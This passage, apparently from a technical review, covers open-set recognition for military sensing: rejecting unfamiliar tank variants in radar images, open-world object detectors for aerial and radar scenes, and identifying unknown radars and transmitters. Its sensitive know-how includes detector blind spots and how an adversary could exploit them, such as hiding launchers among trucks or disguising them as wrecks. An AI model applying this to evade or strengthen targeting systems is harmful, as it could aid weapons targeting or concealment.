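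However, the rejection test had 196 images of each known type, the usual number for a single MSTAR vehicle, so it probably included no unseen variants. It doesn't show how often the system would reject an unfamiliar T-72. A howitzer and a truck are also easier than a T-62 to tell from a T-72.

An anti-drone cage is a much larger change than a different serial number, because it puts new metal over the turret and may hide the shapes underneath. The MSTAR images date from the 1990s and show nothing like it, so good results on unseen serial numbers are not evidence that a recognizer would identify a vehicle fitted with a cage.

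Whether a modified tank should count as known depends partly on what the label is for. If an operator needs to know a tank's type, a T-72 with a cage is still a T-72, and a system that rejected every modified vehicle would be of little use in a war where crews keep modifying them. If the label is for choosing a weapon, added armor may matter more than the tank's type.

If the cage hides everything that distinguishes a T-72 from a T-62, the label "T-72" is a guess even when it is right, and rejection is the better answer. If enough of the tank remains visible, the most useful answer would be something like "T-72 with unfamiliar equipment". A system that relies on a single familiarity score can't give that answer, because it can only choose between the plain label and "unknown".

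### Separating the kinds of change

A system can detect some changes in conditions without analysing the image. For example, an aircraft's navigation system records the angle at which the radar took each image. Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the training angles of every candidate type and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large, which requires no change to the network.

The check has to cover every type on the list, not only the one the recognizer picks. Suppose the training set has T-72 images at 15° and 60° but BMP-2 images only at 15°. In Shaya's experiments with such gaps, the network labeled most images of the missing types as types that had training images at the steep angle. The recognizer would therefore probably label a BMP-2 at 60° as a T-72. The angle gap for the T-72 is zero, so the risk would show up only in the 45° gap for the BMP-2.

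Shaya did not test the rule, and it would send a lot of images to analysts if the training set had many gaps. The rule also would not help with a T-62 seen at a familiar angle. But the familiarity threshold would no longer have to account for changes of angle, so an engineer could set it for images at familiar angles only.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to identify the kind of change from the image when no instrument records it. They argue, with a supporting proof, that a single score can't do this. Many different images get the same score, so some of them can become more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. Two quite different sources of unfamiliar images can therefore produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

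The proof supports the paper's method less than it may seem to. It shows that such sources exist for any score, but it doesn't show that T-62s and T-72s at a new angle are an example. The same construction works against several scores used together, as long as different images can still have the same value on every score. Adding scores makes confusion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Their method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It works in three steps:

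1. Add noise to the image at several strengths and let the model clean up each version.
2. Compare each noisy version with its cleaned version in several ways, including pixel differences, structure, texture and perceived content.
3. Put all the results into one list of numbers and use it to sort unfamiliar images into groups.

In one test, the groups were small photographs that the researchers had mirrored, partly blacked out or altered to fool a network, along with butterflies and handwritten digits as new classes. Another test used ImageNet as the known data and five sets of unfamiliar images, including handwritten digits. A classifier trained on labeled examples of each group, using several numbers from a diffusion model, chose the right group 71% of the time in the first test and 62% in the second. The best single ordinary detection score gave 53% and 23%, and all the ordinary scores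 combined gave 71% and 34%. For the small photographs, the benefit therefore came from having several numbers rather than from the diffusion model.

Without labeled examples, accuracy fell to 51% and 48%. This matters for target recognition because an engineer can collect pictures of T-72s at other angles but has none of the unknown types. The system could learn to recognize common changes in conditions and treat everything else as a new type, but Jaziri and colleagues did not test this. They also report that their method needs a similar amount of computation to ensembles.

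### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

Another approach, called failure prediction, estimates whether the recognizer's label is correct, not whether the image is unfamiliar. A good failure predictor would give a high score to a T-72 at 30° if the recognizer had labeled it correctly, and a low score to any T-62, since none of the recognizer's labels is correct for it.

Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can be very bad at telling a new target from a known target in new conditions. Shin and Kim tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet categories under changed conditions, such as blur, unusual poses and drawings. With one vision transformer, the highest softmax percentage ranked correct labels above wrong ones with an AUROC of 85%. Nearest-neighbor distance scored 49%, no better than guessing, and the Mahalanobis score 42%. The results depended on the network, and the Mahalanobis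 score reached 81% with another design. But no distance score beat the softmax percentage with any of the three networks they report in detail.

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, adds to the softmax percentage only the information that it lacks. It removes the main directions of variation from the features, since these mostly separate the known classes and the softmax percentage already reflects them. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It then converts both measures to percentiles among correctly labeled images and combines them:

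score = w · log(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) · log(typicality percentile)

The weight w was between 0.70 and 0.95 in the main tests. With w = 0.8, an image at the 90th percentile for softmax but only the 2nd for typicality scores −0.87. An image at the 60th percentile for softmax and the 50th for typicality scores −0.55, so it ranks as more reliable although the network is less confident about it.

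CANARY matched or beat the softmax percentage on AUROC, the main measure of ranking quality, in 382 of 385 combinations of network and condition, but the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 85.4% to 85.5% for the vision transformer and from 83.2% to 84.1% for the weakest network.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method can't catch an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. This reasonably describes a T-62 that the recognizer labels as a T-72. All their test images belonged to known categories, so the results apply to known targets in new conditions and provide little evidence about new targets.

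Confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether a label is correct as conditions move further from the training data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studied classifiers that withhold a label when their confidence is low, using artificial data and tissue images from a different hospital. The more conditions changed, the further the classifiers fell short of the best possible choice of which labels to withhold. A standard correction that brings confidence percentages closer to actual accuracy didn't close the gap, because it barely changes how images are ranked by confidence. Ensembles did improve the ranking.

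If unfamiliarity and likely error are different, a system can test for both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a label only if a familiarity score and a confidence score each pass their own threshold. The two goals can conflict. In their example, training on images made by splicing two photographs together made a network better at detecting handwritten digits as unknown but worse at ranking its own errors on known classes.

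The double test was more reliable than a single score when the unknowns were very different from the known classes, but helped little when they were similar. Part of the measured advantage comes from how the methods were compared. One of the two main measures uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and the best result with two adjustable thresholds can't be worse than the best with one. An engineer who has to set both thresholds before seeing any unknown targets has no guarantee that two will work at least as well as one.

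### Checking many images at once

A surveillance drone collects hundreds of images in one area, and together they can reveal a drop in the recognizer's accuracy that no single image would. Several methods estimate accuracy on such a group even when the images have no labels. One of the simplest uses labeled images from familiar conditions. If the recognizer is 90% accurate on those images, an engineer finds the confidence level that it exceeds on 90% of them. If it exceeds that level on only 60% of the images from a new area, the estimated accuracy there is 60%.

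Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained networks. They scored each method on how well it ranked the networks by true accuracy on a dataset, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking. Most methods did well on artificial changes, such as added blur or noise, but many failed on natural changes. On satellite images from other times and regions, the confidence method above scored 0.96 and another scored −0.31.

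The methods did worst where the networks had learned a misleading cue. On a set where most waterbirds in training appear over water, only one of the ten methods ranked the networks well on waterbirds over land, and the confidence method scored 0.22. The MSTAR backgrounds are a cue of this kind, which is a reason to doubt that these estimates would carry over to recognizers trained on MSTAR. A military user also needs a warning that the one network in service has become unreliable, which is not quite the same as a good ranking of many networks.

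*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called D3M. It gives the network a randomly varying last layer, so the network can produce many slightly different sets of labels for the same group of images. D3M compares each set with the network's average prediction and records the highest rate of disagreement. Before deployment, it does this for many groups of familiar images. In the field, it raises an alarm when a new group's highest disagreement rate exceeds that of 90% of the familiar groups.

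An alarm should react to harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records where accuracy barely changed over several years. On tissue images from a new hospital, where accuracy dropped, it raised an alarm for 89% of groups of 10 images and 99% of groups of 50. It was less sensitive to a milder change, a newly collected version of a standard photograph set, where it flagged 40% of groups of 10 and 74% of groups of 50. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged only 4% of the groups of 50 photographs. An older disagreement method did better than D3M on groups of 50 photographs, but it needs the training data and further training in the field.

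A drone operator could use such an alarm to treat all labels from an area with more caution, or to ask for images from another angle. A missile with only one image of one vehicle could not use it. The alarm also doesn't identify which images triggered it. Like an ensemble, it would miss T-62s that every version of the network labels as T-72s.

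## Finding unknown objects in a scene instead of dismissing them as background

Every score and threshold described so far applies to an image chip that a detector has already cut out of the larger image. If the detector misses an unfamiliar rocket launcher, the recognizer never processes it and so cannot reject it as unknown. The operator gets no indication that anything is there, whereas a wrong label would at least have drawn attention to the spot.

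### How training hides a launcher

Modern detectors locate and label objects with one network. They learn by comparing the boxes the network proposes with the boxes annotators drew around known objects. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two equal boxes offset by half their width have an IoU of 0.33.

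Faster R-CNN, a common detector design, first proposes boxes that may contain an object and then labels them. *OSAD* (Xiao, Li and Wang, 2024), a study of aircraft in radar images, gives typical rules for the first step. A box counts as an object if its overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) with an annotated box is above 0.7, and as background if it is below 0.3. Newer detectors of the DETR family propose a fixed number of boxes, match one to each annotated object, and treat the rest as background (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025, *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*).

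Suppose a training image shows two T-72s and a rocket launcher, and the annotators drew boxes only around the tanks. For each proposed box, the network estimates the probability p that it contains an object. The loss is:

−log p, if the box matches an annotated object

−log(1 − p), if it counts as background

Early in training, the launcher's features resemble those of the tanks, so the box around it might have a p of 0.8. The box overlaps no annotation, so its loss is 1.61. Lowering p to 0.1 would cut the loss to 0.11. A patch of grass with a p of 0.02 has a loss of 0.02. With this formula, the gradient on a box's logit equals the error in p, so it is 40 times as large for the launcher as for the grass. After many such images, launchers score close to zero. When one appears in the field, its box falls below the cutoff and the system produces no output.

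The detector isn't directly trained to suppress a launcher type that was missing from the training images, but it still learned what an object is from known types alone. Han, Kim and Park (2026) point out in *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* that annotators also overlook some known objects, which the detector then learns to treat as background.

In the aircraft study, Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector, was trained on five aircraft types and then tested on images that also contained three others. Judging by the published counts, one test included about 340 aircraft of the unknown types. The detector gave such aircraft a known label 108 times, so at least two thirds of them received no confident label.

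### Remedies

Open-world object detection requires a detector to find known objects, mark all others as "unknown" and learn new types once someone has annotated them. A later section covers learning new types. ORE, the 2021 system that introduced the task, builds on Faster R-CNN. During training, it looks for boxes that score high as objects but match no annotation, and provisionally labels them "unknown". In the example, the launcher's box would be used in training as an unknown object instead of background. ORE then separates known from unknown objects by energy, the score described earlier.

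ORE's weakness is that its provisional labels come from the same first stage that the loss trains to ignore launchers. It also needs a validation set with annotated unknown objects, so Xiao, Li and Wang left it out of their comparison. OW-DETR (2022) instead takes its provisional unknowns from unmatched boxes where the network's internal features respond most strongly. In a radar image, those boxes could just as well contain a metal roof or a fence.

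PROB (2023) does not use provisional labels. It fits a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the features of all annotated objects, whatever their type. The closer a box's features are to the center, the higher its class-agnostic objectness, a measure of how object-like it is regardless of type. An unfamiliar launcher can score well if its features are similar enough to those of tanks and trucks, but the distribution still describes only what the known objects have in common.

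A detector can also learn objectness from how well a box fits an object. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains part of its network to predict each box's IoU with the nearest annotated object, and leaves boxes with an IoU of 0.3 or less out of this loss. The launcher's box overlaps no annotated object, so it no longer lowers the launcher's objectness score. The part of the network that assigns types still learns from that box, but only that it is "not a known type", which is true of both launchers and grass. In a trial with five hidden classes, the detector found 70.6% of the hidden objects when this loss left out boxes with an IoU of up to 0.2, and 60.4% when it included every box with any overlap.

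The NEST team also traced what happened to 15,704 unknown objects in everyday photographs, starting with RandBox, a 2023 detector that begins with random boxes instead of learned proposals. With outputs for known classes only, RandBox placed a box on 67% of the unknown objects and labeled every one as a known class, however low the score. It labeled trucks as cars 66% of the time. Adding a "not known" output fixed almost all of these labels, but the detector found only 0.5% of the unknown objects, because it keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image and empty background scored higher as "not known" than real objects did. Reversing the ranking raised the share found to 37.6%, and ranking by predicted fit raised it to 43.5%.

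So this detector had already produced boxes for the unknown objects. The result may not carry over to Faster R-CNN, whose learned first stage can discard an unknown object before ranking.

Two other recent methods use different evidence to find unknown objects. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) leaves a trained detector unchanged and attaches a small classifier called NAN-SPOT. Its main new input is the average strength of a box's active features, and it also uses the detector's confidence and the box's size and position. Training takes minutes but requires several hundred images in which the unknown objects are annotated too. Han and colleagues show the detector two altered versions of each image and treat a box as unknown if it scores high as an object but gets different class scores in the two versions. They separately try to recover known objects that annotators missed,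 so that an overlooked T-72 doesn't become an example of an unknown vehicle.

### Measuring what a detector misses

Detection research uses three measures for unknown objects:

unknown recall = unknown objects marked "unknown" / all unknown objects

absolute open-set error = number of known labels placed on unknown objects

wilderness impact = (precision without unknown objects / precision with them) − 1

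Precision is the share of known-class labels that are correct. Suppose a detector assigns 100 known-class labels in a test without unknown vehicles, and 90 are correct. The engineer then adds 100 unknown vehicles. The detector marks 30 as "unknown", gives 20 a known-class label and does not detect the other 50. Unknown recall is 30% and the absolute open-set error is 20. Precision falls from 90% to 75% (90 of 120), so the wilderness impact is 0.90/0.75 − 1, or 0.20.

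If the detector had ignored all 100 unknown vehicles, its open-set error and wilderness impact would both be zero, the best possible scores. Only unknown recall would reveal the failure. Wilderness impact can also be zero when the detector mislabels objects, because researchers compute it at one chosen operating point. In one of the aircraft tests, Faster R-CNN had a wilderness impact of zero and an open-set error of 35. The open-set error counts boxes rather than objects, so OW-DETR could score 3,755 in a test with only 1,853 unknown objects.

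The standard measure for known classes is mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over all levels of recall and then over the classes. The table shows results on a common benchmark of everyday photographs, with 20 known and 60 unknown classes. OWOBJ, a 2025 addition to PROB, brings back provisional labels in a softer form.

| Detector | Known mAP | Unknown recall | Open-set error |
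|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR (2022) | 59.2% | 7.5% | 10,240 |
| PROB (2023) | 59.5% | 19.4% | 5,195 |
| RandBox (2023) | 61.8% | 10.6% | 4,498 |
| PROB with OWOBJ (2025) | 61.4% | 23.6% | 3,102 |
| NEST (2026) | 62.4% | 43.5% | 4,376 |

The share of unknown objects that detectors find has risen almost sixfold in four years without worsening performance on known classes, but the best detector still misses more than half of them. It also wrongly assigns known labels more often than PROB with OWOBJ does.

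Part of NEST's lead comes from marking more boxes as "unknown". On a second benchmark, it found 42.5% of the unknown objects, compared with 14.4% for OrthogonalDet, a 2024 detector. When the researchers limited NEST to the same number of "unknown" boxes as OrthogonalDet, about 12 per image, it found 20.7%.

NAN-SPOT's advantage over PROB was in labeling. On photographs with unusually thorough annotations, the two had similar unknown recall under a stricter requirement for how well boxes must fit (39.2% for NAN-SPOT and 37.6% for PROB), but NAN-SPOT's open-set error was 308 and PROB's was 1,855. The comparison favors NAN-SPOT because PROB had no annotated unknown objects to learn from.

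### Tests on radar and aerial images

Xiao, Li and Wang tested their own detector on 57 large radar images, with a resolution of about one meter, from China's Gaofen-3 satellite. The detector's first stage estimates how well a box is centered on an object and how well it fits, and scores the box by the square root of the product, instead of classifying it as object or background. The detector then uses distance from prototypes to reject unknown aircraft types.

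In the test with about 340 unknown aircraft, the new detector's average precision was 94.5% for known types and 18.4% for unknown ones. Faster R-CNN scored zero on unknown types because it has no "unknown" output. PROSER, an older method that adds a placeholder class for unknowns, reached 17.3%. The new detector had a clearer advantage in avoiding wrong labels, with an open-set error of 64, compared with 110 for PROSER and 108 for Faster R-CNN.

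In the NATO paper *Radar target recognition based on open set YOLO*, Meucci, Ghio and colleagues (2022) trained YOLO, a fast detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass, on radar images generated from the MSTAR collection of vehicles. The test images contained both known and unknown targets. Meucci and colleagues kept the ordinary YOLO detector and developed two methods of processing its output that each let it identify unknown targets. Many other open-set detectors use a new classifier or an extra background class.

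Processing YOLO's output is attractive for a system already in service because the network doesn't have to change. But it can only correct boxes that YOLO has produced. It can change a false "T-72" to "unknown", but it can't recover a launcher that YOLO treated as background. MSTAR is also an easy test for such misses, because its unknown vehicles are bright objects on open ground, much like the known ones.

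Larger tests use aerial photographs. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called HyRS-OWOD. It represents boxes in a curved space where general concepts such as "ship" tend to lie near the center and specific ones such as "destroyer" near the edge. A box that scores high as an object but lies near the center probably contains an unknown object. The table compares HyRS-OWOD with earlier detectors, including one by Hu and colleagues (2026) that uses a general-purpose model for outlining objects. The DIOR dataset had 16 known and 4 unknown classes, and the DOTA dataset had 8 of each.

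| Detector | DIOR, known mAP | DIOR, unknown recall | DOTA, known mAP | DOTA, unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 50.6% | 14.2% | 41.9% | 15.0% |
| OW-DETR | 51.6% | 18.5% | 43.6% | 13.8% |
| PROB | 53.9% | 23.4% | 43.1% | 19.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 57.7% | 42.9% | 48.0% | 36.4% |
| HyRS-OWOD | 71.3% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 36.9% |

Most of the gain on known DIOR classes comes from a stronger base detector, which already reached 69.2%. On a third, smaller dataset, the additions raised unknown recall from 45.2% to 58.9% but lowered known mAP from 91.9% to 89.1%.

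These collections contain stadiums, bridges, tennis courts and storage tanks as well as vehicles, so results on them are weak evidence of how well a system would find camouflaged equipment at the edge of a wood. There is even less evidence for infrared images. The thermal test by Safaei and colleagues measured how well a system classified vehicles, but not whether it could find unknown ones in a scene.

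### "Unknown tracked vehicle"

A label such as "unknown tracked vehicle" distinguishes an unfamiliar launcher from a garden shed, which "unknown" alone doesn't. To produce these more specific labels, the engineer arranges the known types in a tree, with individual types at the ends of the branches and broader groups above them. The detector assigns a known object to its type and an unknown object to the most specific group that fits.

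BOUND, the detector that Zhang, Lu and Betz introduced in 2025, builds the tree into training. It multiplies each type's score by the score of its group, raised to a power that the network learns. If the T-72 scores 0.9, "tracked vehicle" scores 0.5 and the power is 1, the T-72's score becomes 0.45. Training therefore penalizes errors about the group heavily, which pushes the network to get the groups right.

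The tree also reduces background suppression. BOUND trains the detector to treat an unmatched box as none of the known types, but not to rule out that it is a vehicle. If the launcher's box then scores higher for some group than the lowest-scoring annotated object in the same image, BOUND relabels it as a possible object. The researchers report higher unknown recall than earlier detectors with no loss on known classes, although at least one of those detectors, RandBox, had a higher mAP on the known classes.

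NEST assigns objects to groups after detection. It represents each known type as a cloud in feature space and each group as the combined clouds of its members, widened to leave room for types not in the training data. Training repeatedly withholds a known type. If the T-72 were withheld, for example, the system would have to assign T-72 images to the "tracked vehicle" group using only what it had learned about the BMP-2.

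An unknown object can be assigned to a group only if at least two of the group's branches contain known types. If the known types are the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, "tracked vehicle" qualifies, but "wheeled vehicle" does not because it contains only the BTR-70. A T-62 or a tracked launcher could therefore be labeled an "unknown tracked vehicle", while an unfamiliar truck could only be labeled an "unknown object". The grading also can't correct the error if the detector has already labeled a T-62 as a T-72.

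On everyday photographs with 60 known classes, NEST assigned the right group, such as "animal" or "furniture", to 49.5% of the unknown objects it found, compared with 37.5% without the widening. The closest competitor, a method Inkawhich helped develop, reached 45.4%. It moves down the tree as long as its confidence stays above a threshold set on known types. With only 20 known classes, NEST reached 65.0%, but that task was easier because "object" was the right answer for about half of the unknown objects. None of these groups is as narrow as "tracked vehicle", so accuracy on military equipment could be quite different.

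*Prompt-Free Unknown Label Generation for Open World Detection in Remote Sensing* (Azeem, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HSGDet, a detector that not only finds unknown objects in aerial images but also names them. Text-prompted detectors can name new objects too, but someone must first tell them what to look for. On three datasets, HSGDet found 39% to 43% of unknown objects, and its mean average precision on known classes was 52% to 59%. Of 150 objects it named badly, 37% were at least half hidden and 30% were no more than 32 pixels across. Military vehicles are often this small in aerial images, and they are often hidden because their crews park them under trees and nets.

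HSGDet also uses an object's surroundings. This raised average precision for large vehicles on one dataset from 46.8% to 58.9%, because fuel trucks and cargo trucks look almost alike from above but tend to park in different places. For ships, the gain was less than two points. An enemy could exploit this by parking a launcher among cargo trucks at a warehouse.

### Rocks, wrecks and buildings

Unknown recall does not measure false alarms. The NEST researchers point out that a detector would find almost everything if it covered the image with a dense grid of boxes and marked them all "unknown". They exclude two recent detectors from their comparison because these keep a varying number of boxes per image, up to 10,000 in one case.

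Researchers avoid penalizing extra boxes because many of them contain real objects that nobody annotated. When the NAN-SPOT team rechecked about 900 photographs, the number of annotated unknown objects rose from 433 to 1,853. Under the earlier annotations, detecting one of the missing objects would have looked like a false alarm.

Better annotation solves only part of the problem for a military user. A good class-agnostic detector should find rocks, burned-out trucks and farm buildings, because they are all objects. If the known classes are all military vehicles, researchers would count each of these detections as a correct "unknown", but an operator would consider it a false alarm.

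With 60 known classes, NEST found 18.4% of the unknown objects using its 8.7 highest-ranked "unknown" boxes per image, and 37.2% using 53.1 boxes. Doubling recall therefore took about six times as many boxes, which over 1,000 images means checking 53,100 instead of 8,700. These results come from everyday photographs, which are more cluttered than a desert but perhaps not more than a town.

An engineer can remove some of this clutter. Aerial and radar images have a known scale, so the system can discard boxes the size of a house. Annotators can also add buildings, rocks and wrecks to the training data as known classes, so that the detector can assign objects to those classes instead of labeling them "unknown". Images of these objects are much easier to collect than images of enemy launchers. Wrecks would remain difficult, since a damaged T-72 resembles an intact one in many ways, and a crew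 could disguise a working launcher as a wreck.

Another filter, used by HSGDet, is to create a new category only after collecting several similar unknown objects. Requiring ten similar objects instead of three cut the number of new categories from 68 to 19 and the wilderness impact from 9.2 to 3.4, while unknown recall fell only from 38.4% to 37.2%. The rule suits surveys of large areas, where real types are more likely than odd shadows to recur, but it would never create a category for a single launcher in a valley.

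## Detecting unknown radars and radio transmitters

Military receivers may detect a launcher hidden from cameras under trees when its radar transmits. They intercept radar and radio signals and try to identify the emitter, the device that sent them. *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* (Casterline, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) notes that a traditional jamming system has to identify a radar before it can choose which preprogrammed technique to use against it. If the system labels a new radar as a known one, it may choose a technique designed for a different radar.

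### Types and individuals

Radar type recognition compares a signal's pulses with a library of recorded emitters to identify the model of radar that sent them. Specific emitter identification (SEI) tries to recognize an individual transmitter from small flaws in its hardware. Two radars of the same model may be designed to send identical pulses, but their amplifiers and oscillators always differ slightly. An analyst learns what a radar can do from its type, and can use SEI to find out whether it is the same radar they tracked last week.

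In type recognition, an unknown can be a radar model missing from the library or a familiar radar operating in an unrecorded mode. In SEI, a transmitter can be unknown even if its model is familiar. For example, if an enemy unit receives a new radar of a known model, type recognition should identify the model, and SEI should report that the particular radar is unknown.

### From pulses to a library match

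A typical system for pulsed radars works in five steps:

1. The receiver detects each pulse and records its arrival time, frequency, width, direction and strength in a short record called a pulse descriptor word.
2. Software sorts the pulses by source, because pulses from several radars arrive mixed together.
3. For each source, it works out features such as the pulse repetition interval (the time between pulses) and the scan pattern (how the strength rises and falls as the antenna sweeps past).
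4. It compares these features with the library, or passes them to a trained recognizer.
5. If no entry fits, or the recognizer's score is below a threshold, it reports "unknown".

SEI usually works on the sampled waveform itself, because a pulse descriptor word leaves out the fine distortions that distinguish one transmitter from another.

The table gives the ranges for six of the 12 radars in a dataset that *WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025) uses to test pulse sorting. A library entry could contain similar ranges.

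| Radar | Frequency (MHz) | Pulse width (µs) | Repetition interval (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,591–9,619 | 8–9 | 37–147 |
| 2 | 9,610–9,620 | 8–10 | 37–148 |
| 3 | 9,606–9,612 | 9–10 | 37–63 |
| 5 | 9,592–9,625 | 9–11 | 37–113 |
| 9 | 9,558–9,613 | 9–10 | 16–52 |
| 12 | 2,825–2,841 | 33–38 | 398–508 |

A signal at 9,612 MHz with 9-microsecond pulses every 50 microseconds fits the first five rows. A new radar with the same values would fit them too, so a system that only compares ranges could not reject it. The system could easily reject a new radar at 5,000 MHz, which would fit none of the 12 rows.

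Sorting errors can also make the system report an unknown radar that doesn't exist. Suppose two identical radars in the same direction each send a pulse every 100 microseconds, one of them 30 microseconds after the other. The software may treat them as a single radar whose intervals alternate between 30 and 70 microseconds, a pattern that may match nothing in the library. Newer radars make sorting even harder. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that software-defined radars can change their parameters from pulse to pulse, and that one such radar could imitate several at once.

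*Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) describes a way to sort pulses by radar when the number of active radars is unknown. A neural network maps each pulse to a point in feature space, and a clustering algorithm groups nearby points. Agnihotri and Kaur tested the method on simulated pulses, in batches of 256 that contained about nine active transmitters on average. The F1 score, which is high only if the groups are both pure and complete, was 0.58 out of 1. The score may be lower for new radars, because the training and test pulses came from different parts of the same ten files, so many of the transmitters probably appeared in both. With sorting at this level, the library comparison would often start from a mixed or incomplete group of pulses.

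### Rejecting unknown radar types

Charlish and Apfeld (2021), in *Recognition of Unknown Radar Emitters With Machine Learning*, treat a radar's emissions as a language in which small units combine into larger ones. They compared six approaches based on two kinds of model. A Markov chain predicts the next unit from only the current one, while a long short-term memory network can also use earlier units. In ten scenarios with different combinations of known and unknown radars, the approaches reliably identified radars as unknown when they used no known waveforms, even when the data were corrupted. Unknown radars more similar to known ones were harder to detect.

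The order and timing of a radar's tasks may help detect these near unknowns. In *Identification of Radar Emitter Type with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Apfeld, Charlish and Ascheid (2020) applied the same language model to three versions of an example radar, each of which scheduled its tasks differently. This let them tell the versions apart even though all three used mainly the same emission parameters. A new radar that uses familiar waveforms might therefore still stand out by its scheduling, although the test included only known versions.

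*Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning* (Scholl, 2025) replaces pulse descriptors with a spectrogram, an image of how a signal's frequencies change over time. This also works for radars that transmit continuously instead of in pulses. Scholl's network classified 50 radar emitters with 97% accuracy, and he investigated two methods for detecting emitters missing from the training data.

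Casterline and colleagues tested a method that rejects unknown signals and then groups them. It recognizes a signal's modulation, the way the transmitter varies the wave to carry information, which can help identify the emitter. In training, the network compares three signals at a time, two with the same modulation and one with a different one, and learns to place the matching pair closer together. The system then rejects any signal whose Mahalanobis distance from every known modulation is too large, and looks for clusters among the rejected signals.

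The researchers trained the network on 22 modulations and held out two others. When the signals were ten times as strong as the noise, the system grouped 90% of those with one held-out modulation into a new cluster and 88% of those with the other into a second. It rejected another 9% and 6%, respectively, without assigning them to a cluster. It also rejected at most about 4% of the signals with each known modulation. An operator could therefore see that there were two new kinds of signal, although the system also produced a third cluster that didn't correspond to any real kind. All the signals were synthetic communications signals, so the test doesn't show how well the method would group radar signals.

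### Known radars in unrecorded modes

A multifunction radar switches between modes for searching, tracking and other tasks, and each mode can have its own frequencies, pulse widths and pulse intervals. *Bayesian Non-parametric Hidden Markov Model for Agile Radar Pulse Sequences Streaming Analysis* (2023) notes that the information needed to train a mode recognizer is hard to obtain and can become outdated as new radars and signals appear. Armed forces also keep some modes unused in peacetime so that opponents can't record them.

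Ideally, the system would label this case "known radar, unknown mode", much like "T-72 with unfamiliar equipment". However, the new pulses may have nothing in common with the recorded ones. A system that identifies radars only by their pulse parameters would then have no evidence linking the new pulses to the known radar, so its best answer would be "unknown".

SEI could in principle connect a transmitter's different modes, because the hardware stays the same when the mode changes. The transmitter's fingerprint would have to stay recognizable across waveforms. White and colleagues could test this with their recordings of two waveforms from each transmitter, but so far they have trained and tested on each waveform separately.

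### Drones identified by their radio links

Gao and colleagues tested open-set type recognition, which aims to name the model, on the control and video signals of civilian drones. They used 25 classes (24 kinds of drone and remote controller, plus background noise) and held out five as unknowns.

Gao and colleagues generate artificial signals and keep those that the trained network misclassifies as known drones. They then retrain only the network's last layer, with these signals as an extra "unknown" class, and apply OpenMax. They leave the other layers unchanged because retraining the whole network would make the artificial signals easy to separate from real ones, and therefore no longer useful as stand-ins for real unknowns.

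The system correctly labeled 95.1% of the known signals and rejected 96.1% of the unknown ones. It even rejected 98.8% of signals from the Skydroid T10 controller, although the similarly named T12 was among the known types. But the signals were unusually clean, whereas an air-defense unit would want to identify a drone while it is still far away and its signal is weak. Fifteen of the types transmitted indoors, five meters from the receiver, and the researchers left out medium- and long-range recordings because some were very weak or contained no signal. Without a noise-removal step, the system rejected only 65.0% of the unknown signals.

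### Fingerprints of individual transmitters

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SEI-SHIELD*, describe a received signal with a simple formula:

r(t) = h(t) · f(x(t)) + n(t)

Here x is the signal the transmitter is meant to send, f is the distortion its hardware adds, h is the effect of the path through the air, and n is noise. SEI has to recover f from r, even though x, h and n also vary. The formula leaves out the distortions the receiver adds.

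White and colleagues at University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory recorded radar-like pulses from 12 software-defined radios of the same model and batch. When the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise, the better of two neural networks identified the radios with an F1 score above 0.98. When the signal was only ten times as strong, the network's score fell to 0.71 for a plain pulse and 0.57 for one that sweeps through a range of frequencies. When signal and noise were equally strong, it did little better than guessing.

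Those results come from favorable conditions. The training and test pulses came from the same session and receiver channel, and the researchers chose when to stop training by checking the test data. They also set each radio's filter narrower than the sweeping pulse, which exaggerates the differences between radios. The collection includes recordings from a second day, from other receiver channels and from transmitters warmed on a hot plate, but White and colleagues have not yet reported results across these conditions. They also have not tested whether the system can reject an unknown radio, which would be easy to do by leaving one of the 12 out of training.

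Many methods for rejecting unknown individual emitters are also used in image recognition. *Online Specific Emitter Identification via Collision-Alleviated Signal Hash* (2025) lists one that uses the highest softmax percentage and was tested on Wi-Fi devices, one that forms compact clusters in feature space and was tested on devices using the ZigBee radio standard, and one that adds an extra class trained on generated signals.

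### Checking a signal against enrolled devices

Verification means checking whether a signal comes from the transmitter it appears to come from. A friendly drone may send an identity that an enemy could copy. An enemy radar sends no identity, but its pulse parameters may match those of a radar already on file, and its fingerprint could confirm or contradict the match.

*Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint library for detecting unknown transmitters. For each enrolled device, the library stores the average features of the training signals, the covariance of those features, and the signals' Mahalanobis distances from the average. Each device's threshold is the distance that 95% of its training signals fall within. The system finds the enrolled device closest to a new signal and rejects the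 signal if the distance exceeds that device's threshold. Otherwise, an ordinary classifier identifies the device.

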